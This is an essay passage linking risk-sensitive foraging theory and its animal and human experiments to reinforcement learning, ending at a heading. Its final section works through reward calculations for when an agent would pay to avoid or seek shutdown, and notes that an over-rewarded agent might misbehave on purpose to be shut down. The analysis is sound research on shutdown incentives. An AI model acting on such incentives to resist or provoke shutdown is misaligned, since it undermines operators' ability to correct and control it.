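For a bird that starts exactly on the line, McNamara and Houston give the chance of survival as σ₂/(σ₁ + σ₂), where σ₂ belongs to the variable option. The chance is 3/4 here and approaches 1 as σ₂ grows relative to σ₁.

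Under the switching rule, a bird below the line should gamble again after a loss, because the loss puts it further below the line. Only a win can give it a reason to change. Houston and Rosenström point out that the rule therefore never predicts a switch away from the variable option after a loss.

Repeated choices change the value of food as well. Suppose a bird needs 3 units at dusk and dies at once if its reserves reach 0. In each period, the steady source leaves its reserves unchanged, while the variable source adds or removes 1 unit with equal probability. Working backward from dusk gives the chance of survival under the best choices:

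| Periods left | With 1 unit | With 2 units | With 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (dusk) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 |

With three periods left, a bird with 2 units should gamble. It moves either to 3 units, where it is safe, or to 1 unit, where it still has a 0.25 chance of surviving, so gambling gives it an average survival chance of 0.625. Every unit has some value at this stage, although only the third will matter at dusk. Houston and Rosenström show the same effect in a continuous model, where the value of reserves is a step function at dusk but an S-shaped curve earlier in the day.

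A long winter also smooths the step at R in the value of reserves. A bird that only just survives tonight starts tomorrow with almost nothing, so reserves above R are worth having even though they don't affect whether it survives tonight.

### Daytime starvation and predators

The basic rule does not account for starvation before dusk. McNamara and Houston also consider an animal that can forage without a break and dies only if its reserves reach zero. In each period, it gains one unit with probability p or loses one with probability q. If p is greater than q and the animal can store any amount of food, its chance of ever starving when it starts with x units is (q/p)ˣ, which is the gambler's ruin formula again.

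Suppose one source gives +1 with probability 0.15 and −1 with probability 0.05, and another gives +1 with probability 0.5 and −1 with probability 0.4. Both give an average gain of 0.1 per period, but the first is steadier. An animal starting with 5 units has about a 0.4% chance of starving with the first source and 33% with the second. The first source is better at every level of reserves, including the lowest.

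Being close to starvation is therefore not in itself a reason to gamble. The bird at dusk gambles because playing safe would probably kill it, while this animal has no deadline and can recover slowly. Houston and Rosenström make a similar objection to the claim that animals and people should take risks whenever they are far from a goal.

If a bird can starve both by day and by night, it should play safe early in the day whatever its reserves. Near dusk, it should play safe if its reserves are very low, to avoid starving immediately, gamble if they are somewhat higher, to get through the night, and play safe if they are plentiful. The risk of a long break in feeding can have a similar effect. In a model of foraging shrews that McNamara and Houston describe, the animal gambles at intermediate reserves to build up enough to survive such a break.

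If food is too scarce on average for an animal to recover slowly, variability becomes more useful. McNamara and Houston calculated death rates for an animal whose reserves hold up to 20 units and fall on average whatever it eats. The table compares two options, with variances of 0.1 and 0.9 per period.

| Average loss per period | Always steadier option | Always more variable option | Best use of both |
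|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 units | 27.9 deaths | 37.5 deaths | 14.8 deaths |
| 0.04 units | 90.9 deaths | 51.6 deaths | 29.4 deaths |

The figures are deaths per 10,000 periods. In the harsher environment, an animal that always gambles does better than one that never gambles, but in both environments an animal that can switch does best. It plays safe when its reserves are high, because it can't store all of a lucky find, and may gamble when its reserves are low.

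Predators and disease can also kill the animal. If this background mortality is the same for every option and only survival matters, it multiplies every option's chance of survival by the same factor, so the best choice stays the same. But if one option is more dangerous, the animal has to weigh food against safety.

*Fatness and fitness* (Higginson, McNamara and Houston, 2016) models an animal that meets predators only while foraging. Fat makes the animal easier to catch, so with full reserves it is three times as likely to die in an attack as with none. The animal should forage when its reserves are below a threshold and rest when they are above it. More predators lower the threshold, so the animal accepts a greater risk of starving.

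Too little fat is far more dangerous to the animal than too much. Each extra unit of reserves steeply reduces the chance that a run of bad luck will starve it, while the danger from predators rises slowly. The best threshold is therefore high enough to make starvation rare, and predators cause most of the deaths. Higginson and colleagues conclude that the danger of starvation can strongly affect behaviour even when starvation is extremely uncommon. Counting deaths by cause would therefore badly understate the influence of starvation risk.

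### Breeding as a second threshold

An animal may need one amount of food to survive and a larger amount to breed. In an example from Houston and Rosenström, survival takes 10 units of food and is worth 5, and having at least 14 units also allows the animal to breed, which raises the total value to 7. Each option below averages 12 units.

| Option | Possible amounts | Average value |
|---|---|---|
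| Steady | 12 | 5 |
| Moderately variable | 10 or 14 | 6 |
| Highly variable | 8 or 16 | 3.5 |

The moderate option is best because it gives the animal a chance to breed without endangering its survival. Under the energy budget rule, the animal should choose the steady option, since 12 units are more than enough for the night. An experimenter who saw it choose variable food would count that as evidence against the rule, even though the choice is the best one.

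Lim and colleagues describe a version with normally distributed reserves. Survival needs 1 unit, breeding needs 3, and the two count equally. An animal certain to have 2.9 units survives but doesn't breed, for a value of 0.5. If its reserves still average 2.9 units but have a standard deviation of 1, its chance of survival falls by only 3 percentage points while its chance of breeding rises from zero to 46%, which raises the value to about 0.72.

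Background mortality matters once breeding is included, even if it is the same for every option. Suppose an animal needs 4 more units of food to breed. Steady food adds 1 unit a day, while variable food adds 4 or removes 2 with equal probability, so both average 1 unit a day. Each day the animal also has a 0.1 probability of dying from other causes.

If the animal eats only steady food, it must survive four days to breed, and it does so 66% of the time. If it tries the variable food once and then eats steady food, it must survive either one day or seven, and it breeds 69% of the time. But if its reserves are so low that losing 2 units would starve it, it breeds only 45% of the time when it gambles. The animal should therefore gamble unless a loss would starve it.

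McNamara and Houston report the same pattern for a model in which an animal turns surplus food into offspring. When food is sufficient on average and there is some background mortality, the animal should play safe at low reserves and gamble at high ones. It should gamble over a wider range of reserves as the environment becomes more dangerous. Without background mortality, it should always play safe. When food is insufficient on average, it should gamble at every level of reserves, whereas an animal concerned only with survival would play safe when its reserves were high.

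The same reasoning favours variable delays. If food may disappear before the animal can eat it, each extra step of waiting reduces the chance of eating by less than the step before, because the food is less likely to still be there. If the chance of loss is 10% per step, an animal that always waits 10 steps gets the food 35% of the time, while one with an even chance of waiting 0 or 20 steps gets it 56% of the time.

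### How much a wrong choice costs

The energy budget rule gives the better option but not how much better it is. Lim and colleagues measure the difference as the survival chance with variable food minus the survival chance with perfectly steady food of the same mean. With R = 10 and a standard deviation of 3 for the variable food, the figures are:

| Mean reserves at dusk | Survival, steady food | Survival, variable food | Cost of the wrong choice |
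|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 2% | 2 points |
| 7 | 0% | 16% | 16 points |
| 9 | 0% | 37% | 37 points |
| 11 | 100% | 63% | 37 points |
| 13 | 100% | 84% | 16 points |
| 16 | 100% | 98% | 2 points |

Natural selection should therefore favour the rule strongly near the threshold and weakly far from it. Lim and colleagues call this the gradual budget rule. A well-fed bird that eats variable food at a mean of 16 breaks the ordinary rule but barely reduces its chance of survival. Its choice may then depend on something the survival model leaves out, such as breeding.

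This makes the theory more realistic but also harder to disprove, because almost any choice far from the threshold fits it. A fair test would measure the same animals over a wide range of average intakes. If the theory is right, their preferences should be strongest just above and just below the threshold, in opposite directions, and weaker further from it.

How often an animal faces a choice matters too. McNamara and Houston define the canonical cost of a choice as the future reproduction the animal loses by making that choice once and behaving optimally afterwards. They multiply this cost by the probability that the animal is in the situation where the choice arises. If a bird usually has sufficient food, failing to gamble near dusk can greatly reduce its future reproduction, but the bird is seldom so short of food that gambling would help.

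In their model, a bird that always took the steadier food died only slightly more often than one that followed the best policy, while a bird that always took the more variable food died much more often. Selection for caution should therefore be stronger than selection for well-timed gambling. A learner trained on its own experience has a similar difficulty, because it gets little practice in situations it rarely reaches.

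### Asset protection and terminal investment

Animals also take risks that make death more likely, not less. Suppose an action adds g to an animal's expected number of offspring but has a probability p of killing it before it can have any of the others it expects, V. The action is worth taking if

g > pV

An animal should take fewer risks with its life when it expects more future offspring. Suppose a parent bird can save half a chick on average by working harder to feed its brood, but this raises its chance of dying before the next season by 10 percentage points. A young parent that expects 8 more offspring would lose 0.8 on average, so it should hold back. An old parent that expects only 2 more would lose 0.2, so it should make the effort. Biologists call this greater effort near the end of life terminal investment.

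*Asset protection in juvenile salmon* (2002) describes a related principle from Clark. Animals should become less willing to risk being eaten as they accumulate assets that will help them reproduce, such as body size, but generally more willing as the feeding season progresses.

Both effects appear in a simple example. Suppose a young fish can grow 1 centimetre a week in safe water or 2 in dangerous water, where a predator eats it with probability 0.1 each week. At the end of the season, its expected number of offspring is proportional to its length if it is alive, and zero otherwise. Each week, it should choose dangerous water only if feeding safely for the rest of the season would leave it shorter than 9 centimetres.

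| Present length | Weeks left | Final length if it feeds safely | Best choice now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 5 | 10 cm | Safe water |
| 5 cm | 2 | 7 cm | Dangerous water |
| 8 cm | 2 | 10 cm | Safe water |

An extra centimetre is worth the same to every fish, but a fish that is already long or still has time to grow loses more if a predator eats it. A fish with little time left to grow may seem as desperate as the starving bird, but it takes risks for a different reason. The bird accepts variability in food to improve its chance of survival, whereas the fish accepts a lower chance of survival because, on average, it gains more growth than it loses.

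The same inequality determines whether an agent that maximises expected return should take a shortcut that might end its episode. The agent may become less careful near a time limit simply because it has less future reward to lose.

### Matching the two problems

McNamara and Houston describe their breeding model as a problem in Markov decision theory, which also underlies reinforcement learning. The terms in foraging and reinforcement learning correspond as follows.

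| Foraging animal | Reinforcement learner |
|---|---|
| Reserves and time of day | State |
| Choice of food source | Action |
| Foraging strategy | Policy |
| Food | Charge, money or another resource |
| Offspring | Reward |
| Reproductive value | Value function |
| Starvation or death from a predator | Termination |
| Dusk | Time limit |
| Chance of surviving other dangers in each period | Discount factor |
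| Canonical cost | Advantage, with the sign reversed |

Reproductive value plays the same role in an animal's decisions as the value function does in a learner's, and both depend on the surroundings as well as the individual. The same reserves are worth less to a bird when a cold night is coming, just as the same battery charge is worth less to a rover on a track with poorer sites.

Both problems can also be solved from the end. If V(x, t) is the animal's reproductive value with reserves x at time t, and offspring come only later, then

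V(x, t) = max over options of Σ P(y | x, option) V(y, t + 1)

The sum runs over the reserves y that the animal may have in the next period. A dead animal has a value of zero. The corresponding equation for an agent is

V(s) = max over actions of E[r + γV(s′)]

The reward r appears because an agent may collect reward at every step. A model of an animal that breeds while it forages needs a similar term. Background mortality discounts the animal's future offspring just as random termination discounts an agent's future reward. Discounting therefore makes an agent, like the animal whose food may disappear, prefer a variable delay before a fixed reward to a constant delay with the same mean.

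Dusk is closer to a truncation than to a termination. Foraging stops, but the bird lives on if it has enough reserves, and the value at dusk includes that future. In models of a whole winter, ecologists use the solution for one day to set the dusk values for the day before, and repeat this until the daily policy stops changing. A learner similarly adds the estimated value of the next state at a cut-off. A learner that treated a time limit as a termination would resemble a bird with no reason to carry reserves into the night.

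Ecologists start with the probabilities and calculate the best policy from them. Most reinforcement learners have to estimate values from experience, and errors in those estimates can also make them risk-seeking or risk-averse.

### Where the match fails

Natural selection made survival matter to animals because a dead animal has no more offspring. An animal can't have a negative number of future offspring, so, leaving aside effects on relatives, dying early never improves its prospects by itself. An animal may still give up its life in exchange for enough offspring.

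A designer decides how much reward a learner loses by terminating, and a penalty on each step can make ending early better than continuing. So before using a foraging model to predict that an agent will protect its future, someone has to check that the agent's reward makes continuing better than terminating.

Autzen notes that economists usually take a person's attitude to variability as given, while biologists who study foraging derive an animal's attitude from its chances of surviving and reproducing. The analysis of an ordinary reinforcement learner follows the biologists' approach, but derives the attitude from a return the designer chose.

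An agent also restarts after each termination, so it may adjust its policy thousands of times in training, whereas a bird that starves cannot learn from its death. In this respect, an episode corresponds to an animal's life, and training to natural selection over many generations.

Even then, training and natural selection can average outcomes differently. Ordinary training aims to maximize mean return over episodes, while a family line's growth multiplies across generations. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, compare a steady strategy that yields 1.8 with a variable one that yields 0.2 or 3.8 with equal probability and so has a higher mean of 2.

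If all members of a family line share the same luck and make one such choice per generation, a good generation and a bad one together multiply the line's numbers by 3.8 × 0.2 = 0.76. This variable line typically shrinks by about 13% per generation, while a steady line grows by 80%. If each member's luck is independent, good and bad results balance out within a generation, and a large variable line grows faster than a steady one.

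In simulations by Haaland and colleagues, variable strategies evolved when individuals' luck was less closely shared and when each individual made more decisions before reproducing. When decisions were few and luck was shared, selection favoured caution even if it lowered the average number of offspring. An agent trained to maximise mean return has no such reason to be cautious, unless its designer builds compounding into the reward.

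Finally, an animal has no principal who bears its losses. In the coin game, the agent's opening flip makes ruin more likely and is worthwhile only because someone else absorbs the losses beyond the agent's budget. The starving bird's gamble raises its chance of survival and leaves no debt. The bird is more like the gambler who needs 100 units, because both take risks to reach a threshold they would probably miss by playing safe.

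## Tests of the theory on animals, people and simulated foragers

The energy budget rule predicts that an animal will switch from steady to variable food when its expected intake falls below its needs. A preference for either kind of food is weak evidence about the rule, because imperfect learning can also produce one. A proper test changes the animal's energy budget, gives both options the same average amount of food, and checks whether the preference changes in the predicted direction.

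### Juncos

Thomas Caraco, Steven Martindale and Thomas Whittam published the first such test in 1980, using seven yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds. Each bird chose repeatedly between two feeding stations. One always gave the same number of seeds, while the other gave more or fewer at random, with the same average. The five birds that could expect to meet their daily needs preferred the constant station, while the four that couldn't preferred the variable one. Two birds experienced both conditions, and both switched preference.

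Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, ran a larger version with a related species. To keep its weight steady, a junco ate about 765 millet seeds over a ten-hour day, including 163 in the first 90 minutes. Caraco then took the food away for one, two or four hours before feeding the bird at a fixed average rate. In each experiment, the bird made 24 forced visits to learn what the stations offered, followed by 25 free choices. Caraco counted it as a preference if the bird chose one station at least 18 times. The table's third column gives the number of seeds a bird could expect to eat by the end of the day, after the first 163. It needed 602 to reach its daily total of 765.

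| Hours without food | Seeds per hour afterwards | Expected seeds | Preferred constant | No preference | Preferred variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 900 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 90 | 585 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| 4 | 60 | 270 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The switch is very clear, though all 84 experiments came from four birds, and only two of those went through all three conditions.

The birds may not have switched for the reason the theory gives. The variable station never gave more than twice its average, so a hungry bird that got the maximum on every visit would have collected 540 seeds, still short of 602. A well-fed bird that took the most variable food all day, 0 or 10 seeds per visit, would have fallen short less than once in 100,000 days. On these figures, neither choice made much difference to whether the bird met its needs that day. A bird can probably survive a night on less than it takes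 to keep its weight steady, so choosing variable food may have helped the hungry birds. But a lower threshold would have made variable food even safer for the well-fed birds, which mostly avoided it.

Caraco and four colleagues later changed the birds' needs instead of their food, by varying the temperature. Yellow-eyed juncos chose between three seeds every time and an even chance of none or six. They preferred the constant option at 19°C, when three seeds per trial covered their needs, and the gamble at 1°C, when three seeds were not enough. Bateson (2002), in *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences*, calls this experiment the clearest demonstration of the effect.

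### The wider record

In 1996, Alex Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson reviewed 59 studies of 28 species, including insects, fish, birds and mammals. Most of the animals responded to variability, but their preference depended on what varied. They were mostly risk-averse or indifferent when the amount of food varied, but almost always preferred the variable option when the delay before food varied.

Newer experiments have weakened the pattern for amounts. Houston and Rosenström list 17 results in which animals or people preferred an even chance of a large or small amount to a sure amount with the same mean. The subjects included pigeons, rats, gorillas, macaques and Siberian jays.

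A 2013 review by Kacelnik and El Mouden is the most direct check on the energy budget rule, because it covered only experiments that changed the animals' energy budgets. When the amount of food varied, the predicted switch appeared in just 10 of 35 studies, and failures became more common over time. If each study had a 5% chance of showing the switch by accident, about two of the 35 would show it, so ten successes suggest that the effect is sometimes real. However, researchers are more likely to publish a positive result than a failure, so the true success rate is probably below 10 in 35.

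Houston and Rosenström conclude that the evidence supports no simple general account of these preferences, whether based on evolution or on how animals make decisions. Small changes in procedure can matter as much as hunger. In one experiment they describe, gorillas and orangutans were indifferent when a single cup had a 1 in *n* chance of hiding food, but preferred the gamble when one of *n* cups was sure to hide it, even though the odds were identical. Rhesus macaques often gamble in laboratory tasks, yet they were risk-averse when foraging in a large enclosure.

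### Mice, rats and lizards

Deprived mice have done the opposite of what the rule predicts. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, Leblond, Fan and colleagues (2011) let mice press one lever for a sure drop of sugar solution or another for a one-in-eight chance of a drop eight times as large. Six mice with free access to food and water pressed both levers about equally. When deprived of water, and later of food, the same mice preferred the sure drop. Under water deprivation, this preference was strongest at the start of each one-hour session and disappeared after about 40 minutes, as the mice drank their fill.

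Leblond and colleagues say that this falsifies the energy budget rule if a deprived animal counts as one with a negative budget. The mice were hungry, but they got ordinary food an hour after each session, which kept them at about 85% of their normal weight, so the sugar probably made little difference to their survival. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that hunger itself makes animals gamble, but weaker evidence against a model in which an animal gambles because the safe option wouldn't provide enough food to survive.

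Rats became less risk-averse in a poorer environment, but they didn't become risk-seeking. Garcia and Wikenheiser (2025), in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, let four rats move between two arenas where food pellets arrived more and more slowly. One arena gave single pellets, and the other gave two at a time but half as often. When the rats had to wait 5 seconds between arenas, they spent less time in the more variable one. When the wait was 30 seconds, which made the environment poorer, they divided their time equally.

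The longer wait reduced the average from 70 pellets per session to 61, so the rats tolerated more variability as food became scarcer. The rule predicts this change, though Garcia and Wikenheiser also describe the result as contrary to it. The test was mild in any case, because the rats received extra food outside the task to keep their weight stable, and a poor session never put them in danger.

The theory's clearest recent success comes from a rock-dwelling lizard in southern India. In *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, Banerjee and Thaker (2025) trained lizards to associate one colour of dish with two mealworms (the constant dish) and another with an even chance of none or four (the variable dish). They then offered the choice to 24 fed lizards every day and to 22 starved lizards every third day, after 48 hours without food. Each lizard could choose 28 times. On average, the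 fed lizards chose the constant dish 9.9 times and the variable dish 7.3 times, while the starved lizards chose the constant dish 7.5 times and the variable dish 10 times.

The preference reversed as predicted, but only from about 58% constant to 57% variable, a much smaller change than in the juncos. Banerjee and Thaker did not measure the lizards' energy budgets. The two groups ate similar numbers of mealworms over the experiment, and their average changes in body mass did not differ significantly, although the starved group's trials took about three times as long. Lizards use little energy compared with birds, so two days without food may have made them hungry without bringing them near starvation.

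### Why an animal might not switch

The energy budget rule assumes that the forager knows the odds. Real animals have to learn them, and Kacelnik and El Mouden argued that this makes even the rule's early successes surprising. A junco that has visited a station 12 times has only a rough idea of how much food it gives on average. The hot stove effect can also put an animal off variable food.

The order of an animal's choices gives more direct evidence of learning. Houston and Rosenström note that rats, monkeys and people often repeat a gamble after a win and abandon it after a loss. The energy budget rule predicts the opposite response to a loss. Houston and Rosenström recommend analysing whole sequences of choices, because an overall preference of 60% for variable food could come from either pattern.

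Perception can also make an animal risk-averse. Under the Weber–Fechner law, a sensation grows roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, so going from 1 seed to 5 feels like a bigger change than going from 5 to 9. An animal that values food on this scale will judge a gamble between two equally likely amounts by their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is lower than their ordinary mean.

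De Agrò, Grimwade and colleagues (2021), in *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, tested this with black garden ants. Each ant learned to associate one scent with a sugar solution of fixed strength and another with a solution that alternated between weak and strong. It then chose between two paths, each marked with one of the scents. The table gives the strengths in moles per litre and the estimated probability that an ant chose the path with the fixed solution's scent.

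| Steady feeder | Variable feeder | Ordinary mean of variable feeder | Geometric mean of variable feeder | Chose steady feeder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.1 or 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 91% |
| 0.55 | 0.1 or 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 79% |
| 0.30 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 54% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 or 2.0 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 43% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 or 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 18% |

In the second row, most ants chose the feeder with less sugar on average. In the third, where the geometric mean of the variable feeder equalled the strength of the steady one, they had no clear preference. In the fourth, the theory predicts that ants would prefer the variable feeder, but they showed no significant preference. De Agrò and colleagues suggest that ants may not perceive a strength of 2.0 as better than 1.5, which would have made the two feeders seem more alike.

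A logarithmic scale could explain why so many animals avoid variable amounts however hungry they are. It can't explain a switch to gambling, or the 17 results that Houston and Rosenström list, because on this scale an even gamble is always worth less than its mean.

A different mechanism may explain the preference for variable delays. Suppose an animal divides the food from each visit by the time the visit took, then averages these rates. A seed after 10 seconds gives a rate of 0.1 per second. A seed after either 5 or 15 seconds, equally likely, gives an average rate of 0.133, so the animal prefers the variable delay even though the mean wait is the same. It should be indifferent between the variable delay and a fixed delay of 7.5 seconds. Bateson reports that starlings' choices matched this kind of prediction quantitatively.

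Averaging the rates of individual visits also makes an animal avoid variable amounts if larger meals take longer to eat. If every visit takes 5 seconds plus 1 second per seed, getting three seeds every time gives a rate of 3/8, or 0.375 seeds per second. An even chance of none or six gives an average of 0 and 6/11, or 0.27. One rule can therefore produce both patterns that Kacelnik and Bateson found in 1996, without a survival threshold. The rule doesn't depend on hunger either, and two attempts to change starlings' preferences by changing their food intake failed.

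Many of the failures may also have come from experiments in which the threshold was too far away to matter, as the gradual budget rule of Lim and colleagues implies. Laboratory animals rarely get close to starvation, because their keepers feed them after the session and have ethical and practical reasons to keep them alive. But the juncos' strong preferences don't fit this explanation well, since they also seem to have been far from the threshold.

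Some animals may respond to more than one threshold. Houston and Rosenström discuss rufous hummingbirds that preferred flowers with a moderately variable amount of nectar to both steadier and more variable ones. A survival threshold alone can't explain this preference, but adding a threshold for breeding can.

In the wild, researchers must also show that the options differ in variability. In *Risk-sensitive foraging does not explain condition-dependent choices in settling reef fish larvae*, Bogdan, Dingeldein and colleagues (2020) asked why small young wrasse often live alone when groups are safer. They suspected that solitary fish were gambling on an occasional very good meal. But in 230 fish, they found no evidence that food or growth varied more among solitary fish than among grouped ones, though their samples were too small to detect a modest difference.

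### People near a threshold

People respond to thresholds reliably in laboratory games. In a typical game, a player must finish with a minimum number of points to receive any money. de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, summarise several such experiments, mostly with students or online participants. Players took fewer risks when above the threshold and more when below it. The experimenters had told players exactly where the threshold was, so the games show that people can work out or learn how to respond to one, but not that such thresholds shape the risks they take in ordinary life.

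De Courson and colleagues looked for a natural threshold in a survey of 232 French and 240 British adults, who answered questions every month for up to a year. They assumed that people care most about having enough for their basic needs. Researchers call this level of resources the desperation threshold. As with the bird in winter, a person just above the threshold should avoid risk and a person well below it should take risks. Better-off people should also take more risks than those just above the threshold, so a graph of risk taking against resources should form a V.

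The researchers measured risk taking by offering each person a hypothetical 50% chance of €800 against seven sure amounts, from €100 to €700, and counting how many times the person chose the gamble. Someone who wanted the most money on average would choose it at least three times, but the participants averaged 2.3. Because the task offered only gains, the predicted switch was at about €400 below the threshold, where a sure €400 would be just enough to reach it.

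De Courson and colleagues measured resources in two ways. The objective measure compared household income with unavoidable costs such as rent and energy. The subjective measure asked people how likely they thought they were to become destitute or to lose their home or job. The table gives the share of responses at each extreme.

| Responses | Never chose the gamble | Chose it more than four times |
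|---|---|---|
| All | 17.4% | 6.0% |
| Lowest 5% by objective resources | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Lowest 5% by subjective resources | 23.7% | 12.0% |

Anyone who chose the gamble more than four times had turned down a sure €500 for a gamble worth €400 on average. This was twice as common among people who felt poorest as in the whole sample, but even they were about twice as likely to refuse every gamble as to choose it more than four times. The difference between 8.4% and 6.0% was not statistically significant.

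De Courson and colleagues found the predicted V when they fitted two straight lines to the subjective measure. Risk taking fell steeply as resources rose through the lowest 3.9% of responses, then increased slowly. A smooth curve did not fit the same data significantly better than a single straight line. With the objective measure, a straight line fitted best, and the two-line model showed no significant slope at the lowest resource levels.

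The evidence for a V is therefore weak. The steep part rests on roughly 190 responses, and one person could give several of them. De Courson and colleagues suggest that people's own assessments reflect savings and future bills, which the study's objective measure missed. They also point out that a very anxious person might both feel close to ruin and say they would gamble, without one causing the other.

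The data better fit a simpler prediction, that a poor group should contain both cautious and reckless members even if no V is visible. This should happen if people have different thresholds and researchers can measure resources only roughly. The variance in risk taking was 35% higher among people who found it very difficult to manage financially than among the others. Poorer people were no more likely to give inconsistent answers, so confusion about the questions probably doesn't explain the difference.

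Changes within the same person would be better evidence of cause. De Courson and colleagues cite a study which found that older Americans who depended heavily on social security were more willing to take risks shortly before their payments arrived, which fits the theory. But in the team's own survey data, people tended to take fewer risks when their objective resources fell. Most participants were above the level at which the theory predicts gambling, so this may be the cautious side of the V.

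### Simulated foragers

A simulation can put an agent on the edge of starvation, which experimenters can't easily do with animals or people. But if the modeller has written a threshold into the agent's objective and calculated its best policy, a switch to gambling only confirms the mathematics.

*Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?* (De Courson and Nettle, 2021) presents a model of this kind. Each agent has a stock of resources and suffers a fixed loss of fitness whenever the stock falls below zero. At each step it can forage alone for no net change, cooperate with others for a modest gain, or try to steal from a cooperating group. In the standard version, an attempted theft has a two-in-three chance of gaining 5 units and a one-in-three chance of losing 10, so the average gain is zero.

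The best policy switches sharply near the threshold. An agent with a low enough stock should steal, because no other action can lift its stock above zero in a single step. An agent with slightly more should forage alone, even when most others are trustworthy, because a failed attempt at cooperation could push its stock below zero. An agent with still more can risk cooperating if enough of the others are honest.

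Doubling the punishment for stealing from 10 to 20 hardly changes this policy, even though stealing then loses units on average. For an agent that would be below the threshold anyway, falling further matters much less than getting back above it. This is true even though the agent bears the whole loss, unlike the agent in the coin game. Prospects of recovery have a bigger effect. If resources tend to return to the average by themselves, an agent must be much poorer before stealing is its best choice.

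De Courson and Nettle built a desperation threshold into the agents' fitness and calculated the best policy by working backwards, as ecologists do for the bird in winter. The agents learned only how trustworthy their neighbours were. The model shows what such a threshold would imply, but gives no evidence that a learner would discover the policy by trial and error.

Other modellers reward a learning agent directly for satisfying its hunger. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed this approach, called homeostatic reinforcement learning, in 2014. The agent has a target level of reserves, and its reward is how much eating reduces a measure of its distance from that target. The designer's choice of measure can alone determine whether the agent gambles when hungry.

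Suppose the agent is d units short of its target, and the measure is d². If it eats x units, then

reward = d² − (d − x)²

For food with mean μ and variance σ², the average reward is

d² − (d − μ)² − σ²

Variability in food lowers the agent's expected reward by the variance, σ², however hungry the agent is. If it is 10 units short, a certain 3 units gives a reward of 51, while an even chance of 0 or 6 gives 42 on average. If it is 20 units short, the rewards are 111 and 102. The agent prefers the steady food by 9 in both cases, so it never switches to the variable food as it gets hungrier.

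If the measure is instead the square root of the distance, the agent's better choice between the same two foods changes as it nears its target. At 10 units short, the steady food gives a reward of 0.52 and the gamble gives 0.58 on average, so the agent should gamble. At 3 units short, the steady food takes it to its target and gives a reward of 1.73. The gamble gives no reward, because 6 units would leave it 3 units above the target, just as far away as before. The agent's reward has no threshold and it can't starve, so it follows something like the energy budget rule only because of the exponent in its reward.

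The car that Pardo and colleagues trained to reach an exit before a deadline comes closer to having learned when to switch to taking risks, because its reward did not specify when to do so. A comparable test of foraging would show the learner its reserves and the time until dusk, reward it only for surviving the night, and check whether it gambled when the steady food source would not provide enough to survive.

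## When a trained agent should be expected to avoid shutdown

A starving bird gambles because it would have no more offspring if it died. A reinforcement learner that is shut down loses the reward it would otherwise have collected, and the designer's choices can make that total positive, zero or negative. An agent shows instrumental self-preservation if it avoids shutdown because continued operation earns more reward or serves another goal, even if it has no fear of death or wish to exist.

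### What an agent would pay to keep running

Suppose an agent can give up k units of immediate reward to lower the chance of shutdown by p. Let V_on be its expected return if it continues and V_off its expected return from shutdown, including any payment or penalty. An agent that maximises expected return gains from the trade when

p(V_on − V_off) > k

If an agent has 50 steps left and receives +1 per step and nothing after shutdown, lowering the probability of shutdown by 0.1 raises its expected return by 0.1 × 50 = 5. At −1 per step, the same change lowers its expected return by 5, so the agent would give up as much as 5 in reward to make shutdown 0.1 more likely. The table extends the example to other rewards, and every row treats the time limit as a termination.

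| Reward rule | Value of continuing | Value of shutdown | Most the agent would pay for a change of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 per step, 50 steps left | 50 | 0 | 5 to continue |
| −1 per step, 50 steps left | −50 | 0 | 5 to stop |
| −1 per step, plus 80 for finishing at step 50 | 30 | 0 | 3 to continue |
| +1 per step, 5 steps left | 5 | 0 | 0.5 to continue |
| +1 per step, 50 steps left, γ = 0.9 | 9.95 | 0 | About 1 to continue |
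| +1 per step, 50 steps left, penalty of 50 for shutdown | 50 | −50 | 10 to continue |
| +1 per step, 50 steps left, payment of 50 for shutdown | 50 | 50 | Nothing |
| +1 per step, 50 steps left, payment of 80 for shutdown | 50 | 80 | 3 to stop |

A per-step penalty makes an agent seek shutdown only if the remaining penalties outweigh all the other reward still to come. A nearby time limit weakens the incentive to continue only if the agent treats the limit as a termination. If it treats the limit as a truncation and the discount factor γ is 0.99, an agent earning +1 per step values continuing at 100 however close the limit is. It would accept a penalty of 10 to avoid shutdown even on the last step.

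A reward for shutdown can cancel the agent's incentive to avoid it, but the right amount changes during the episode. A reward of 50 that makes the agent indifferent with 50 steps left makes it seek shutdown with 20 steps left. Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference proposal therefore uses a correction that changes over time to keep shutdown and continuing equally valuable to the agent. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman et al., 2024) objects that such an agent would behave as though shutdown were impossible, and so would have no reason to keep its off switch working. If the reward is larger than the amount needed for indifference, the agent may misbehave on purpose so that its operators shut it down.

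The same dependence on sign appears in AIXI, a very general model of intelligence. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, and no real computer could run it. The probabilities it assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They prove that the agent then behaves exactly as if death led to a permanent state with zero reward, even though its design doesn't specify that reward.

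Martin and colleagues then considered a version of the agent that knows its true environment. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, provided some other action has a non-zero value. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, making them all negative, the agent takes a fatal action as soon as one is available. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) counts such an agent as not resisting shutdown, but an agent that stops at the first opportunity does no useful work.

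### When shutdown is nearly certain

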